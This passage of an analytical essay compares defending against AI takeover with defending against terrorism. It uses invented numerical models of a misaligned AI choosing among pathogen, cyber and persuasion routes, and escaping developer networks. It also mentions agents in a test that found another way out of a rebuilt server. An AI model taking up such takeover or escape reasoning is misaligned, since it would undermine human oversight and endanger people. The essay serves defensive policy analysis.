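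Attackers can switch weapons and places as well. Hijackers replaced metal guns with plastic ones, and hand grenades with bottles of flammable liquid. Sandler also argues that a country protecting its own targets may push attacks onto its neighbours, so that each country overspends to look less inviting than the next. Governments defending against an AI would have less reason to compete in this way, because a pandemic or a takeover that began in one country wouldn't stay there. Each government would have a selfish reason to help pay for the weakest country's defences.

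The attacks of 11 September 2001 used a route that officials could have foreseen. In 1986 hijackers in Karachi planned to crash a plane into an Israeli city, and in 1994 another group planned to crash one into Paris. Sandler finds it "rather incomprehensible" that the authorities had dismissed the idea. Most scientists who had considered mirror life similarly dismissed its dangers.

### Defending against chance and against choice

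*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) works out how a defender with a limited budget should protect several sites against chance events, such as floods, and against an attacker who chooses where to strike. The defender should spend the money where it prevents the most damage if the threat is chance, but should spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites if the threat is an attacker, who will look for the weakest one.

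In an invented example, a disaster would kill 100 people at site A or 90 at site B. Each £1 million saves 10 lives at A or 20 at B, and the defender has £4 million.

| How the defender spends it | Deaths at A | Deaths at B | Average, if chance picks the site | Deaths, if an attacker picks the worse site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £4 million on B | 100 | 10 | 55 | 100 |
| £3 million on A, £1 million on B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

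Spending everything on B is the better policy against floods but the worse one against an attacker. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, therefore object to using risk methods designed for engineered systems to analyze terrorism. Terrorists research their options before they decide, so the probability of each attack changes when the defender acts on it.

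Neither way of spending the money protects a site C that the defender doesn't know about. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, analyses one setting where the defender can also pay for border defence or intelligence, which protect every site, including C, if they succeed. Enders similarly recommends going after terrorists' money, weapons and recruits, because doing so hinders every kind of attack. For an AI, the equivalents are computing power, money, passwords and access to laboratories. The amateur who beat Stockfish by exchanging pieces did something like this, without having to guess its next move.

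Governments sometimes prefer an *all-hazards* approach, meaning protection that works in any emergency, natural or deliberate. Zhuang and Bier (2007) point out that this approach doesn't explicitly account for how terrorists will respond and tends to favour emergency response over prevention. Its advantage is that some of its benefit doesn't depend on what the attacker does. Cleaner indoor air, for example, would still reduce ordinary infections if an AI abandoned pathogens and attacked the power grid instead.

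### How an AI differs from a terrorist group

After airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, terrorists turned to kidnapping and assassination, both known methods. The data on metal detectors are good evidence that attackers switch between known routes, but they can't show how dangerous unidentified routes are. Terrorist campaigns also last for decades, so economists can count what happened after each new defence. An AI might attempt a takeover only once, and nobody would see the plans it had considered and dropped.

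An AI's goals could leave it with fewer substitutes for a closed route than terrorists have. A terrorist group that wants publicity can get it almost as well by kidnapping as by hijacking. But an AI that wants lasting control gains nothing from an attack that kills thousands of people and leaves the rest able to switch it off, so most ways of doing terrible damage would be useless to it.

Money and time constrain an AI less than they constrain a terrorist group. Enders and Sandler's 2001 paper models a terrorist group as having limited resources in each period, which it divides between attacks and lawful activity. The group splits its attack budget so that the last dollar spent on each kind of attack brings the same expected gain. If one kind becomes more expensive, the group moves money to the others. An AI that can earn money and copy itself could prepare several routes at once without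 having to choose among them.

An AI might also do very well by lawful means. That could be a good outcome if the AI settled for trading with people or accepted a deal, but it could also be how the AI takes over, as in *AI 2027*.

### A small model

All the numbers in this model are invented. Suppose an AI could cause a catastrophe with a pathogen, with a chance of success of 0.6, by a cyber attack (0.5), or by persuading officials (0.4). There is also an unlisted route with chance $u$. The AI knows all four chances, makes one attempt and takes the best route. Defenders then harden the world against pathogens and cyber attacks so well that each would succeed with a chance of only 0.05. The AI's chance of success goes from

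$$\max(0.6,\,u)\quad\text{to}\quad\max(0.4,\,u)$$

The result depends heavily on $u$ and on who is attacking:

| Attacker | Chance of success before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI that takes the best route, $u$ below 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| The same AI, $u$ = 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| The same AI, $u$ = 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| AI that attacks only if its chance is above 0.5, $u$ below 0.4 | 0.60 | 0 |
| The same cautious AI, $u$ = 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
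| Person who will only use a pathogen | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Defenders can waste a lot of effort this way. Once pathogens and cyber attacks are down to 0.4, strengthening the defenses against them further does nothing to stop an AI that can persuade officials instead, though it still helps a great deal against the person with the pathogen.

If defenders have no idea what $u$ is, they might treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This is an arbitrary choice, but it allows a calculation. When the best listed route has chance $a$, the AI's average chance of success is

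$$\frac{1+a^2}{2}$$

If the AI is not cautious, hardening cuts the average chance of a successful attack from 0.68 to 0.58. Even if defenders closed every listed route completely, the chance would still be 0.5. After hardening, a cautious AI attacks only if $u$ is above 0.5, so the average chance falls from 0.68 to about 0.38. Hardening can therefore reduce the chance about three times as much if AIs are cautious.

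A government also has to consider several attackers at once. Suppose the next attacker is equally likely to be the person with the pathogen or an AI with an unlisted route that has a 0.55 chance of success. Hardening halves the average chance of success, from 0.6 to 0.3, and eleven-twelfths of that reduction comes from stopping the person. A government could reasonably pay for hardening on those grounds, but would be wrong to conclude that hardening had halved the risk from AI.

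The model assumes that the AI knows its chances, but OpenAI's agents in July badly misjudged their situation. An AI that didn't know about the new defences might still choose the pathogen and fail, which gives defenders a reason to keep some defences secret. A secret defence can't deter a cautious AI, though, so defenders can't get both benefits from the same measure.

### What the disagreement is about

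Yudkowsky and Soares in effect put $u$ close to 1 for a superintelligence. They say in *If Anyone Builds It* that current efforts at hardening are far smaller than those they imagine and "fully ineffective for this purpose". If they are right about $u$, the efforts would be ineffective, since the AI's chance of success in the model stays at 0.95 however well defenders protect the listed routes.

People who support hardening can accept that and still make three replies. One is that weaker AIs will come first. An AI near human level may be no better than people at inventing new routes, so for a while $u$ could be low and hardening would work. But $u$ would rise as AI improved, and nobody knows how quickly.

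Another reply is that routes share steps. Suppose every route, including the unlisted one, begins with an escape from the developer's network, and better security cuts the chance of escape from 1 to 0.5. The AI's overall chance of success then halves too, from 0.95 to about 0.48. This again favours protecting developers' networks first, though that wouldn't help with stolen or open-weight models, and a superintelligence might get through almost any network.

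Supporters also value delay. Suppose an attack with a pathogen takes a month and would work with a chance of 0.6 if nobody intervened, while persuading officials takes a year and would work with a chance of 0.4. Suppose also that people have a 10% chance each month of noticing the attack and stopping it. Before hardening, the AI's chance of success with the pathogen is $0.6\times0.9$, or 0.54. Afterwards it has to persuade officials, and its chance is $0.4\times0.9^{12}$, or about 0.11. Hardening has removed about four-fifths of the risk, although persuasion would be only a third less likely to work than the pathogen if nobody intervened. But if an unlisted route takes a month and has a chance of 0.55, the AI will still succeed about half the time, so the benefit of hardening depends as much on the speed of the unlisted route as on how likely it is to work.

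Nobody can measure $u$ for a superintelligence, but researchers could estimate it for current AIs by blocking every route on their list in a test and counting how often agents succeed anyway. Something similar happened in OpenAI's Linux search, where some attacks used a different flaw from the intended one. If the share of such surprises rose with each new model, the pessimists' case would be stronger. If it stayed flat while the models became much better at everything else, I would take hardening more seriously as a defence against AI.

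### The defences side by side

The judgments in this table are rough, especially those about superintelligence:

| Defence | Must people know the route? | Would it hold against a superintelligence? | Do people need AI to build it? | How long does it take? | Does it also stop misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | No | Yes, if anyone achieves it | Increasingly | Unknown | Only if the AI refuses harmful requests |
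| Control at the developer | No, but they must know the AI's channels | Probably not | Partly, for monitoring | Already in use, with gaps | Partly, but not with stolen or open-weight models |
| Restraint in building AI | No | Yes, while everyone holds back | No | Days for one company, probably years for a treaty | It delays it |
| DNA screening | Yes | It would delay an attack at best | No | A year or more | Often |
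| Clean air and respirators | Only that the pathogen is airborne | Partly, unless the AI attacks another way | No | Months for stockpiles, years for buildings | Yes, for airborne pathogens |
| Patching software | They must know the flaw | No | Mostly, to find flaws fast enough | Weeks for a patch, years for the backlog | Yes, if attackers have similar tools |
| Verified software | No, but they must specify what the program may do | Only for what the specification covers | Yes, for large programs | Years | Not if the attacker has a password |
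| Buterin's more advanced defences | Partly | Only if an aligned AI is close behind | Yes | Perhaps a few years, with advanced AI | Yes |
| Several guards and physical limits | They must know what to protect | For a few things, if the AI can't persuade the guards | No | Years | Yes |
| Emergency shutdown | No, but they must know where the AI runs | Only early | No | Years to prepare, hours to carry out | Not once a pathogen is spreading |

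Closing routes looks most promising where attackers have few other routes, as with synthetic DNA. It achieved little at OpenAI in July, when agents soon found another way out of the rebuilt server. The AI in *AI 2027* behaves like the cautious AI in the model.

Many of these defences are also slow. The new American rules on DNA screening take full effect in October 2027, only five months before OpenAI's target date for an AI that can do research on its own. Defenders can't assume they will have time to finish one measure and see how it performs before starting the next.

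### How to divide the effort

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for putting most of the effort into resilience. They say a model often lacks the context to distinguish good uses from bad, such as whether a persuasive email is marketing or a scam. They conclude that defences belong downstream of the model, for example in email filters, where they also work against models that no company controls. They also worry that keeping advanced AI in a few hands would create single points of failure.

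This is sensible advice about misuse. They would reject the idea of a superintelligence with $u$ near 1, so they have little reason to plan for one. If they are wrong, email filters won't help much against such a system.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg argue for *defence in depth* in a 2020 paper, *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. A catastrophe has to start, grow to a global scale and then reach everyone before it causes extinction, and people can try to stop it at each stage. In symbols,

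$$P(\text{extinction})=P(\text{start})\times P(\text{global}\mid\text{start})\times P(\text{everyone}\mid\text{global})$$

Halving the chance of failure at any one of the three stages halves the risk. Early improvements at each stage also tend to be cheaper than later ones, so the paper concludes that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three.

A misaligned superintelligence may be an exception. Suppose it has a 20% chance of starting an attack and a 95% chance of getting past people at each of two later stages. The total risk is about 18%. If resilience cuts both of the 95% chances to 90%, the total falls to 16%, while halving the chance that the attack starts brings it to 9%. Against an engineered virus released by a person, defences at the later stages might be far easier to improve, and the money should then go there.

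*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, rejects the view that everything depends on alignment. It argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and that some of the resulting dangers would arrive before an aligned superintelligence could help, including new biological weapons, drone swarms and technologies that nobody has concretely anticipated. Institutions wouldn't speed up by as much. In the paper's example, if the Cuban missile crisis had happened ten times as fast, President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Having so little time to decide is another reason to settle the rules for a shutdown beforehand.

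Other supporters of hardening claim only that it delays catastrophe. They expect a superintelligence to get past every such measure eventually, but hope that people will have learned to align one by then. If alignment research made no progress in the meantime, the delay would only postpone the catastrophe. If research halved the chance of failure every two years, an extra year would cut that chance by about 29%.

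Hardening could also do harm by giving false comfort. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI attempts a takeover, and hardening lowers its chance of success from 60% to 55%. The risk of a successful takeover falls from 12% to 11%. But if officials felt safer and let companies build more recklessly, the chance of an attempt could rise. A rise to 22% would cancel the benefit, and a rise to 25% would bring the risk of a successful takeover to nearly 14%.

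Nobody has measured whether officials would react this way. Some preparation, such as building food reserves before a shutdown, could instead make them more ready to act. The danger seems greatest when a government announces a single figure for its combined protection against terrorists and AI.

Policymakers have to divide the money before they have good evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" because acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof can leave society exposed. Measures that are useful anyway, such as air filters, avoid most of the dilemma.

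### Who is paying for what in 2026

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has an "AI resilience" programme that covers defence against engineered pandemics, cyber defence, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba reports that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. In biology it will favour measures that work against any pathogen, and in cyber defence it wants to help organisations that can't afford to protect themselves. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought AI's benefits depended mainly on solving alignment, which he now considers "only one part of the puzzle".

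OpenAI also gave $7.5 million in February to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK AI Security Institute created, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. These are among the larger commitments announced in 2026:

| Who pays | How much | For what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 billion in subsidised access to its models | Cyber defence |
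| OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to £200 million | Biological defence in Britain |
| OpenAI Foundation | More than $130 million | The four areas of its resilience programme |
| British government | £100 million | Its AI Biosecurity Lab |
| The Alignment Project's funders | More than £27 million in total | Independent alignment research |

These sums aren't directly comparable. Subsidised access costs OpenAI less than the same amount in cash and brings new users to its products. The same is true of the sponsored access for biodefence developers that OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes. The companies also do a lot of alignment research themselves, which the table leaves out.

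Still, most of the money in the table is for protection against pathogens and cyber attacks, the two routes that defenders understand best. This protection should help a good deal against human attackers. None of these commitments is specifically for emergency shutdowns, hand-operated controls or food reserves, which would be useful even if the attack came by a route nobody had listed.
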